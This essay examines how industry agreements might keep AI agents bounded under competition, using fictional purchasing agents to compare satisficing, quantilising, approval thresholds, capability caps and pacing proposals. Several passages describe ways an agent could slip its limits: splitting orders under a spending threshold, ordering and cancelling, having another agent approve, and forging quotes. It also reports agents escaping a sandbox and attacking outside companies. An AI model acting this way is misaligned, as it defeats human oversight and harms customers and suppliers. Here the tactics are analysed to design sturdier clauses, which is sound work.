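# Industry agreements to keep AI agents bounded under competition

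## Bounded agents and why a rival would drop the limits

An AI agent is software built around one or more AI models that can take actions as well as answer questions, such as searching websites, running code, sending messages or spending money for someone. Some developers deliberately limit what goals their agents pursue, how hard they optimise, or how far they proceed without a human. Such limits can make an agent slower or less effective, so a developer that drops them may take customers from one that keeps them. This worry has led several people and companies to propose that AI developers bind themselves jointly. Most of their 2026 proposals concern how capable AI models may become, how quickly they may improve or who oversees them, rather than how agents are designed. A firm could therefore slow its research drastically and still sell an agent that spends a customer's money unsupervised.

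### What counts as an agent

AI agents have no settled definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the research and found that even leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model directs its own process and tool use. A rule built on OpenAI's wording might not cover an assistant that asks its user before every step, because such an assistant is arguably not working independently. It can still do damage, though, when the user clicks "yes" without reading. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use a broader definition that would cover it: a software system, containing at least one AI model, that operates and takes actions in some environment.

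Purchasing agents are a convenient example because companies already sell them. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reported in November that Amazon was releasing agents that research and buy business software. The customer gives the agent a budget and sets rules for which purchases it must refer to a person. Suppose that two rival firms, Alder and Birch, each sell an agent that buys office equipment, and that a customer wants 200 laptops at under $1,000 apiece within three weeks. (Both firms and all their figures are fictional.) Alder's agent is bounded, while Birch's uses any route open to it to find the best deal it can, and then pays for the laptops.

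### Where the limit can go

Alder could begin by making its agent a satisficer, which looks for an option that meets a set standard, takes it and stops. The economist Herbert Simon described satisficing in 1955 as an account of how people choose. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) identify two elements of his model: an aspiration level, meaning the least that the agent will accept, and a search through the options. Simon thought it more realistic to set a separate level for each attribute than one for overall value, and Alder's agent could work that way, with separate tests for price, delivery date and warranty. It would read quotes as they arrive and accept the first that passes every test, say at $980 a laptop. If nothing passes, Simon's model allows the agent to lower its aspiration level and keep searching, so whoever writes the limit has to decide how far that level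 may fall.

A well-known gap in satisficing is that it sets when an agent may stop searching but not what kind of option it may accept. Building or hiring a maximiser is one very effective way to get a good-enough result. Alder's agent could, in principle, meet its target by handing the order to Birch's maximising agent.

A limit on optimisation strength closes some of that gap. Optimisation strength is how far an agent's choices depart from ordinary behaviour to score higher on its objective. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed a design called the quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. Under this design, Alder would start from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the orders human buyers might place, with each order weighted by how likely buyers are to place it. It would then rank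 the orders by expected score, keep the best fraction q (the best tenth, say) and pick one of those at random.

The random pick makes Alder's agent unlikely to choose high-scoring plans that people rarely use. Suppose the top-scoring plan is to order from ten suppliers at once, let them undercut one another, and cancel nine of the orders on the last day. Birch's agent, which scores plans on price and delivery alone, chooses it. Human buyers hardly ever do this, so the plan has almost no weight in Alder's distribution and Alder's agent almost never picks it. Taylor proved a bound on the risk. Drawing from the best tenth makes any given action at most ten times as likely as it was among ordinary buyers, so the expected harm that the score leaves out is at most ten times theirs. For the best hundredth, the multiple is a hundred.

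The guarantee is only as good as the list of ordinary actions it is based on. Taylor also showed that plain quantilisers behave badly in repeated games, and an agent that haggles with the same suppliers every week may be playing something close to a repeated game.

Alder's remaining option is to limit autonomy, which is how much an agent does, and for how long, without a human approving its steps. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They sort agents by the user's role, which ranges from an operator who directs everything, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to an observer. A purchasing agent that buys small items alone and asks about large ones makes its customer an approver. Rijo (2026), in *Approval threshold*, describes an advertising agent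 with a $20,000 limit that must pause before a $25,000 purchase. Under the same limit, Alder's $196,000 laptop order would have to wait for a person's approval.

Time limits and restricted permissions also count as bounds. Alder might let its agent read any supplier's website but pay only suppliers on an approved list. Similarly, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests giving coding agents read-only access to the internet, plus a short list of sites they may change. Feng and colleagues would treat permissions as part of "agency" and use "autonomy" for supervision. Their example is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised. The distinction is worth keeping in a contract, because a rule about tools alone would let an agent run unattended indefinitely, and a rule about approvals alone would let it touch anything between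 approvals.

### How competition wears the limit down

Alder's agent stops looking when it finds the laptop at $980. Birch's keeps looking and finds the same laptop at $910, which saves the customer $14,000 on the whole order. Birch's agent also pays immediately, while Alder's waits for a manager's approval.

The DeepMind researchers expect satisficers and quantilisers to perform significantly worse in real use. They class both as ways of limiting the amount of optimisation, which they think holds back planning and execution everywhere, and they doubt that the safety gained would be worth it. This was a forecast, as they noted that most of these designs had not been tried in frontier AI systems, the most capable ones of the day. But a limit doesn't always reduce performance. Artinger and colleagues reviewed more than sixty years of work and concluded that satisficing usually loses to optimising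 when the options and their probabilities are known, but can beat more complex strategies when nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance. Buying laptops from a price list is close to the first situation, while signing a five-year contract with a software start-up is closer to the second, where Alder's agent might do perfectly well.

Where limits do handicap an agent, customers may leave, because they see price and speed on every order but seldom see accidents. Matt Yanchyshyn, the Amazon vice president in charge of the marketplace, told Shao that "the most important thing right now in this climate is speed". He has a product to sell, but users' behaviour in at least one other market points the same way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its models and its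 coding agent. Experienced users had shifted towards approving actions automatically, and the longest unsupervised sessions had passed forty minutes.

Alder then has to either drop the limit to match Birch or keep it and shrink, in which case the limit covers fewer customers every year. Either can happen even if nobody at Alder has changed their mind about safety.

Gwern Branwen described this pressure early on, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay responds to the case for "tool AIs", which work out an answer and display it, as Google Maps displays a route, and leave a human to act. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had argued that such systems could be extremely useful and much safer than agents. Gwern's economic reply is that the better the software gets, the more there is to gain by removing the person. The reply rests on Amdahl's law, which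 says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the remaining steps come to dominate. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better software can at most double the system's speed. If Alder's customer takes an hour to sign an order, every order takes at least an hour, however fast the search becomes.

Gwern adds that agents will be better at thinking, because a system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to try next will learn more than one given a fixed set of data. An agent can always behave exactly like a tool by declining to act, so it should never do worse than one, provided it has learned when acting is unhelpful.

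This last argument also applies to bounded agents, since Birch's agent is free to place any order that Alder's would have placed. But it shows only that the unbounded agent does at least as well by the score it optimises, and customers do not pay for the score. The plan with ten suppliers scores best but leaves the customer with nine suppliers who will not deal with it again. Whenever the score omits something the buyer will later have to pay for, the bounded agent may be the better product. The DeepMind researchers make the related point that confining an AI system to well-defined tasks with fixed resources probably gives up little, because most of the work people want from AI requires deep expertise and rarely full independence. Gwern allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

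Some buyers do want limits, especially those who would bear the loss. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that a company which gives one agent access to its email, procurement and payments can collapse decades of financial controls into a single identity. Bill Fitzgerald of Vanta, a firm that automates compliance work, told Shao that he expects agents to make more small purchases on their own, but that deals of seven figures and up will always involve a human. The experienced Claude Code users who stopped approving each step also interrupted the agent more often when something looked odd.

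So for large purchases, the market may keep the approval threshold in place without an agreement. I would not extend this claim any further.

These buyers are asking for approvals, but a finance chief has no obvious reason to want an agent that searches less hard for a low price. The buyers are also protecting their own money. Taylor's example was an agent told to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash, and its owner might be delighted with it.

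### What an agreement could change

Alder and Birch may be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected. Suppose both firms would prefer a market in which everyone sells bounded agents, because accidents are bad for business. Alder can win customers by dropping the limit if Birch keeps it, and will lose customers by keeping the limit if Birch drops it. Birch's managers reason the same way, so both firms drop the limit and end up with the same market shares as before and more accidents. Whether a real market fits this description depends on the size of the gains and losses. If enough buyers prefer the bounded agent, Alder should keep the limit whatever Birch does. If neither firm minds the accidents, they have no reason to agree to keep the limit.

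Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the same reasoning to the pace of AI development, where any laboratory that slows down alone risks commercial and strategic defeat. The article was prompted by "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories are well placed to describe the pressure against slowing research. Their statement is weaker evidence of pressure to drop an approval threshold on a purchasing agent, because a firm that keeps that limit risks losing some orders, not its place at the frontier.

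Under an agreement, the limit would be as burdensome as before, but a customer tired of Alder's approval step would find the same step at Birch. This loss of choice is why such an agreement raises antitrust concerns.

An agreement can take several forms. In a unilateral pledge, Alder says it will keep its $20,000 threshold whatever anyone else does. It needs nobody's consent, and it can withdraw the pledge the day Birch starts taking its customers. In a mutual agreement, each firm's promise depends on the others', so Alder keeps the threshold because Birch does, and each has a reason to check on the other. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on frontier laboratories to set up an agreement of this kind, a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework. It would again govern the speed of development, not the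 design of agents.

A technical standard supplies shared definitions and measurements, but does not by itself oblige anyone to do anything. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the SAE levels of driving automation, a published scale for how much of the driving a car does, as a standard that anchors both regulation and industry practice. Feng and colleagues define five user roles that could serve a similar purpose for agents, and they propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. Alder and Birch could both hold certificates for very different products. The certificates would help buyers who want a limited agent find one, but would do little for a supplier whom Birch's agent has just cancelled on.

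A law binds Birch whether or not it agreed, as well as any firm that enters the market later, but only within the legislature's jurisdiction. These arrangements can also be combined. Firms can write a standard's definitions into a mutual agreement, and a legislature can later make the same terms compulsory. In every case, the drafters have to decide whom the limit binds. Amazon lets the buyer set the guardrails, and the buyer may require a person to approve every purchase or, for chosen categories, none. If Alder and Birch both promise an approval threshold but let customers set it as high as they like, both firms can keep their promise while their agents make purchases of any size without approval.

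## Choosing what the agreement limits

Most of the agreements now proposed would not protect Alder's $20,000 approval threshold, because they limit something else. A drafter can choose between limits on design, capability and pace. For each limit, the drafter needs to know whether it would stop a firm like Birch from removing its agent's bounds, what useful work it would forbid, and which developers it would favour.

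### Limits on design

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They rank systems by how much control passes from people to the model. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses which tools to call, and then whether to continue to another step. At the top level, which they would rule out, it writes and runs new code outside constraints that people set in advance. They argue that the risks to people rise as users give up more control. The scale would suit a contract fairly well, since an engineer can often tell a program's level from how it is built.

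Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues went further the same year by proposing "Scientist AI", a system that is not an agent. One part builds theories to explain the data it receives, another answers questions using those theories, and both give estimates of uncertainty. Such a system could tell a customer which laptop offer is likely to arrive on time, but it would never place the order. The group expects it to speed up scientific research and to act as a guardrail on ordinary agents. Before an agent cancelled nine orders, the guardrail would estimate the chance that cancelling them does harm, and would block the action if that chance was too high. Scientist AI is a research programme, and turning it into terms that rivals could sign would take much more work.

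Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, described a looser limit in November 2025 under the name "humanist superintelligence". He wanted very capable systems that work within limits on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, rather than an unbounded, highly autonomous system. The best argument for this is that much of what people want from advanced AI is help with separate problems. But Suleyman was explaining what Microsoft planned to build. He set no threshold, and no other company had to do anything in return.

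The oldest of these proposals comes closest to the language of a treaty. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement in Beijing that listed several red lines. Under one of them, no AI system should be able to copy itself, improve itself, or build new systems of similar or greater ability without explicit human approval and assistance. The rule is narrow, and it already has signatories on both sides of the rivalry with China, the one that most worries American developers.

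There is no known signed agreement among developers that limits the design of agents. Individuals signed the Beijing statement, and their signatures do not bind any company.

### Limits on capability

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked rival developers to agree on common limits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that these limits would hold until developers understand what their models are doing and have better tools for monitoring them. The developers would also agree on common tests and ways to check one another's safety claims.

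Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, signed a fuller version, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026) quotes its two principles in a short commentary with the same title. The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", superintelligence being AI well beyond human ability. Under the second, a developer could pass each capability threshold only by demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more able. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a measure.

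The best argument for a shared cap comes from OpenAI's experience. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, "at a real competitive cost". Under a shared cap, its rivals would have been held back similarly. A cap also means that drafters don't have to list every dangerous design in advance, because it covers even attacks nobody has imagined yet, provided that only a model above the cap could carry them out.

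The post leaves most of the agreement's terms unspecified. Altman and Brockman say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but Constantin notes that they do not say where to set it, who would check that developers comply, or what would happen to one that did not. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The monitoring criterion does at least point to something people could test, but Downes is largely right that the proposal would not immediately require signatories to do anything differently.

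The second principle has a harder problem. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers schemes in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before going further. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies might carry on much as before with the auditors' approval. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, which is a bad plan if the brakes turn out weaker than expected.

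### Limits on pace

A pace limit governs when developers may reach a given level of capability but does not cap how far they may eventually go. Supporters insist that it differs from a pause. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one of them, Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine onto a car already going 65 miles an hour.

Anthropic made an early offer of this kind in June 2026, when its research body, the Anthropic Institute, said the company would slow down if other developers verifiably did the same. Axios described Anthropic as the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism. A conditional offer requires nothing of a developer until rivals accept, so every developer could make one without anybody slowing down. Its value therefore depends mostly on whether slowdowns can be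 verified. Anthropic planned to spend the following months asking governments, researchers and rival companies whether a coordinated slowdown could work in practice, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. One of those critics, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train".

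In the July 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier", AI company staff asked Washington to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The signatories named no date, rate or threshold. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Employees cannot bind their employers by signing a petition, but this one showed that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could agree on a common request.

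Terms began to appear in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei set out three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors, ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

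Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei said some forms of the second were "legally challenging" and needed government support. He said pacing does not mean halting training. He wanted time for safety research and thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei (2026) turns the plan into an outline for legislation in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. The outline has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and "pacing the frontier". The last is in effect a capability limit, since it would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

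The newest part is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of designing and training their successors. Amodei would slow this with a waiting period, which Lifland (2026) quotes in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Under a 60-day wait, a developer that finished training a significantly more capable model on 1 March could not use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models until the end of April. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially.

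Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research to make later models more capable, though safety and security work can go ahead (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) took the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of the pressure on the company. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and may extend it. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

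Modelling suggests that waits of this length would slow AI progress only a little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The two sets of estimates are not fully independent, because both come from versions of one model of AI progress, built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. All of these delays are well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

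By the same modelling, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since Amodei is talking about how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors, while Lifland is talking about how much extra time it gives everyone else before dangerous capabilities arrive.

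Other pace limits restrict the resources that go into research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and cap the share used for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, accepts that limits on inputs are easy to measure and agree on, but thinks they are also fairly easy to game. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, favour combining a compute cap with a deployment lag, because the cap slows research at once while the lag does more in the long run.

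### Whether the bounds stay on

Most of the design limits would allow Birch's purchasing agent. It places orders through tools that Birch built and writes no code, so it is below the level that Mitchell's group would ban. Its aim is narrow enough to meet Suleyman's limit, since it only buys office equipment. It does not copy or improve itself, so it does not cross the Beijing red line. A rule that allowed only non-agentic systems would take both Birch's and Alder's agents off the market. If the rule instead required a Scientist AI as a guardrail, both agents could stay, and the guardrail would stop Birch's ten-supplier plan only if it classified nine broken orders as harm.

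A capability cap limits the model an agent is built on, but not the agent's budget or supervision. Suppose the members cap models at 100 on some agreed scale, and Alder and Birch both build on a model that scores 80. Birch raises its agent's budget to $2 million and lets it buy all night with nobody watching. Birch still complies, because the model's score hasn't changed. Alder wants to use a new model that scores 105 to compare warranties, with a manager approving every purchase. The agreement forbids this, even though Alder's agent would be more tightly bounded than Birch's.

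The cap does limit how much damage Birch's agent could do. Amodei makes a similar argument from the incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its agents attacked outside companies without being asked to. He writes that a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused catastrophic damage. This is a good reason to want a cap as well as bounds on agents. But the incident also shows that agents can break out of their bounds at a level of capability developers had already reached by July, so a cap above that level would not have prevented the attacks.

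Amodei's waiting period restricts one use of a new model inside the company that trained it. On 2 March, in the example above, the developer may not set its model to work on a successor, but the waiting period does not stop it from licensing the model to Birch. His other principles might restrict that license. One would let the government block a release that presented an unacceptable risk to the public, but a purchasing agent that angers suppliers would almost certainly not meet that standard. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even when they have complied with the new law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A supplier with a cancelled order might sue, which would make removing the bounds more expensive without prohibiting it.

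The cap on research computing could even make matters worse. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% to 19% of its computing power, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. A company with that much extra capacity to sell has a reason to offer agents that run longer and ask for approval less often.

If the drafter wants to keep Alder's approval step, the agreement has to require it. A clause might bar members from selling an agent that can commit more than a stated sum without a person's approval, and from letting customers raise that sum. None of the 2026 proposals described here contains a similar clause.

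### What each limit forbids, and who gains

Such a clause would delay purchases but prohibit very little, since Alder's agent could still buy anything once a person agrees. A ban on agents that write and run their own code could be a much greater burden, because coding agents do this all day. How great would depend largely on what counts as a constraint fixed in advance. The Beijing rule burdened developers very little in 2024. By June 2026, according to Axios, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. The rule allows this as long as people approve and assist, but it will slow developers more as human involvement becomes the slowest part of the work.

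A capability cap forbids the most, because it applies no matter how carefully someone would have used the model. OpenAI's post lists faster scientific discovery, new treatments and defence against cyberattacks among the reasons to keep building smarter AI. A waiting period takes almost nothing directly from the public, because its burden falls on AI research.

Each limit also favours some firms over others. A design limit helps firms that already sell bounded agents and hurts those whose selling point is autonomy. A cap helps the followers, who can catch up while the leader waits at the threshold. Once several firms reach it, they can no longer compete by offering a more capable model, so they may compete harder on price, speed and freedom from approvals, which would add to the pressure that Alder faces.

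Critics suspect that pace limits benefit the leader. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive proposed to slow, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A uniform slowdown would indeed tend to preserve the companies' current ranking. A cap on the percentage of computing power used for research might do the same, since 15% of a large fleet of chips is more than 15% of a small one.

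The argument about competition between countries depends on what the American lead consists of. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real advantage over China is about nine times as much computing power for AI, which slower research would not remove. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones somewhat, because the Chinese companies would have less capable models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal.

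The waiting period is harder to classify because Amodei applies it to a model with "significantly greater capabilities" without specifying greater than what. If the comparison is with the best model anyone has built, only the leader ever waits, and a follower may immediately use a model that matches the leader's to develop its successor. If the comparison is with the developer's own previous model, every developer waits, and the leader keeps its lead.

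## Writing a limit that can be measured

Nobody can check a rule about "significantly greater capabilities" until it specifies a number. A member that is losing customers will then look for ways to meet the number and keep its advantage, as Japanese carmakers did when they advertised 280 horsepower for engines that produced more. So every clause needs a test that an outsider can run, and whoever drafts the clause should look for ways to cheat on the test before members find them.

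### Approvals, spending and hours

Autonomy is probably the easiest limit to put into a contract, because researchers have already published scales for it. Feng and colleagues' scale has five user roles, which they illustrate with the same request to the same agent, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. An operator plans the work, and the agent only suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. A collaborator writes the plan with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take control. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can watch and, at most, switch it off.

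Alder's threshold depends on the line between approver and observer. An inspector can easily test this by giving the agent a $25,000 order and seeing whether it waits for approval. The line between collaborator and consultant is harder to test because a user in either role can change the plan as the work goes on.

A contract that copied this scale would contain a loophole. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the request, human or AI, so that the scale also covers agents that give work to other agents. Birch could then meet an approval rule by having a second agent approve everything the first one proposes. The contract has to say that the approver is human.

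Other scales would rank the same product differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, found that the field had no standard way to classify or measure autonomy, and adapted the scale for self-driving cars. Their lowest grade of autonomy covers systems that conduct a single automated task, and the next covers systems that conduct a range of them. Birch's agent only buys office equipment, so it is arguably near the bottom of this scale, but it is at the top of Feng's because nobody approves its purchases.

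Lassiter and Bent add that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Under such a test, a member could remove every approval step and still lower its autonomy score by switching to a weaker model. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) avoids this by grading an agent's capability separately from the level of autonomy its organisation allows. Capability informs the allowed level but does not determine it. An agreement on bounded agents would limit the allowed level.

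An inspector could also read the agent's code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) scores applications by looking for features in their code that bear on an agent's impact and on human oversight. This is cheaper and safer than testing an unfamiliar agent on real tasks. But a customer can write a short script that presses "approve" whenever the button appears, without changing Alder's code. Inspectors would therefore also need records of real approvals, including how quickly they came.

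An agent can also get around a spending limit. Suppose it needs approval for any order over $20,000. Birch's agent, which has found the laptops at $910, can place ten orders of 20 laptops for $18,200 each without asking anyone. A limit on total monthly spending prevents this. But if the total covers only payments, Birch can go back to its plan of ordering from ten suppliers and cancelling nine. The agent commits its customer to about $1.8 million, cancels most of it, and asks a person to approve the one remaining payment. The limit therefore has to count everything the agent commits the customer to, including orders it later cancels.

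Limits on running time are weaker. If an agent may work for eight hours between approvals, Birch can run fifty copies for eight hours each, or restart the agent just before time runs out. A faster model also does more in eight hours than a slow one. A better limit would count the messages, payments and changes to outside systems that all copies have made since a person last approved something. Permissions need similar care, because an approved website may host its own agents, which will do what the customer's agent is not allowed to do.

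With these repairs, Alder's approval step might become the following clause:

> No member may sell an agent that can commit a customer to more than $20,000 in any 30 days, unless a human approves each further order after seeing the supplier, the price and the cancellation terms. The total includes every order placed by every copy of the agent, even orders that are later cancelled.

This would catch both the split orders and the ten-supplier plan, though a customer who likes the plan can still approve it ten times. Customers may also approve orders without reading them. Members could test for this by planting a few obviously bad orders, with the customer's consent, and counting how many the customer approves.

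### How hard the agent optimises

A limit on optimisation strength has to put a number on how far an agent's choices depart from ordinary ones. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let γ(a) be the probability that a reference policy, such as a typical human buyer, takes action a, and let π(a) be the probability that the agent takes it. The divergence is

D(π‖γ) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/γ(a)).

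For each action, this measure divides the agent's probability by the buyer's and takes the logarithm. It then averages the logarithms, weighting each by how often the agent takes that action. The result is zero if the agent behaves exactly like the buyer, and it grows as the agent favours actions that buyers rarely take.

A quantiliser drops every action outside the best fraction q, then multiplies each remaining probability by 1/q so that they add up to one again. The ratio π(a)/γ(a) is therefore 1/q for every action it might take, and the average logarithm of this ratio is log(1/q). In natural logarithms, that is 2.3 for q = 0.1 and 4.6 for q = 0.01.

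Taylor's guarantee comes from the same ratio. Let c(a) be the harm done by action a that the agent's score leaves out. No action is more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the buyer, so

Σ π(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a).

The left side is the agent's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the human buyer's. If human buyers do an average of $5 of such harm per order, an agent with q = 0.01 does an average of at most $500 per order. It reaches $500 only if all the harmful orders are among the best-scoring 1%.

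This proof assumes that c(a) is never negative. If half of all ordinary orders do a dollar of unscored harm and the other half do a dollar of unscored good, the buyers' average is zero, so a bound of a hundred times that average is also zero. An agent that picked only the harmful half would break the bound. The proof also assumes that an action does the same harm whoever takes it and however many others do the same. One trader who sells a large holding may do no damage, but a million copies of an agent that all sell on the same morning could cause a crash. Finally, the proof assumes that the reference describes what people really do, including their rare and harmful mistakes.

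The contract should cap the ratio between how often the agent takes any single action and how often people do. Capping the divergence instead, say at 2.3 to match a quantiliser at q = 0.1, would lose the guarantee, because the divergence is an average of logarithms and can stay low even when the ratio for one action is enormous. Suppose that one human buyer in a billion would forge a competitor's quote to get a discount, and that Birch's agent does so on a tenth of its orders and otherwise behaves like everyone else. The agent forges quotes a hundred million times as often as people do, but its divergence is only about 1.7, which is under the cap.

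Even that cap fails on long tasks if it applies to each step separately. An agent that draws from the best tenth of choices can be up to ten times as likely as the reference to make a given choice. Over ten steps these ratios multiply, so a given sequence of choices can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. Suppose that at each of ten steps in the ten-supplier plan, one human buyer in ten would place another duplicate order, and that placing one always scores best. A human buyer would complete the plan once in ten billion purchases, while an agent limited to q = 0.1 at every step would complete it every time.

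A drafter who wants a factor of no more than 100 over the whole task has to divide that allowance among the steps. For ten equal steps, this means drawing each choice from the best 63%, because 0.63 to the tenth power is about 0.01. Such an agent would hardly optimise at any one step. Drawing one complete plan from the best 1% of plans instead would keep more of the benefit, but it requires knowing how often people carry out whole plans, and there are far fewer records of those than of single purchases.

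Developers already use similar limits. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that pursues one objective while keeping others above set thresholds, and proves an upper bound on the divergence between the resulting policy and a reference model. But a model's developer normally chooses the reference, so Birch could train its reference model on its own deal-hunting agent's past orders and then report that the new agent barely departs from it. Members would have to agree on a single reference, perhaps built from human purchasing records, and have an outside party maintain it. They would also have to replace it as markets changed, and there would be no human records for new kinds of purchase.

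### Perplexity as a measure of capability

The 2026 proposals to limit capability have led to a dispute about perplexity, the score that OpenAI suggested. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplying these gives 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, which means the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token in the text a probability of 1/2 would score 2.

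Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. They measure it after pretraining, when the model has only learned to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most methods used to build modern AI rely on intelligence that comes from the simpler process of prediction. On that view, a model's loss measures something more basic than its score on any one test does. Ordinary benchmarks stop being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly, and they cover only skills someone thought to test. A falling loss can give warning of new skills before anyone has a test for them and before the developer starts reinforcement learning.

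OpenAI also published its own figures. Stanciuc reported that they start at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, they fall to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's latest public model, and 0.732 for an unreleased one.

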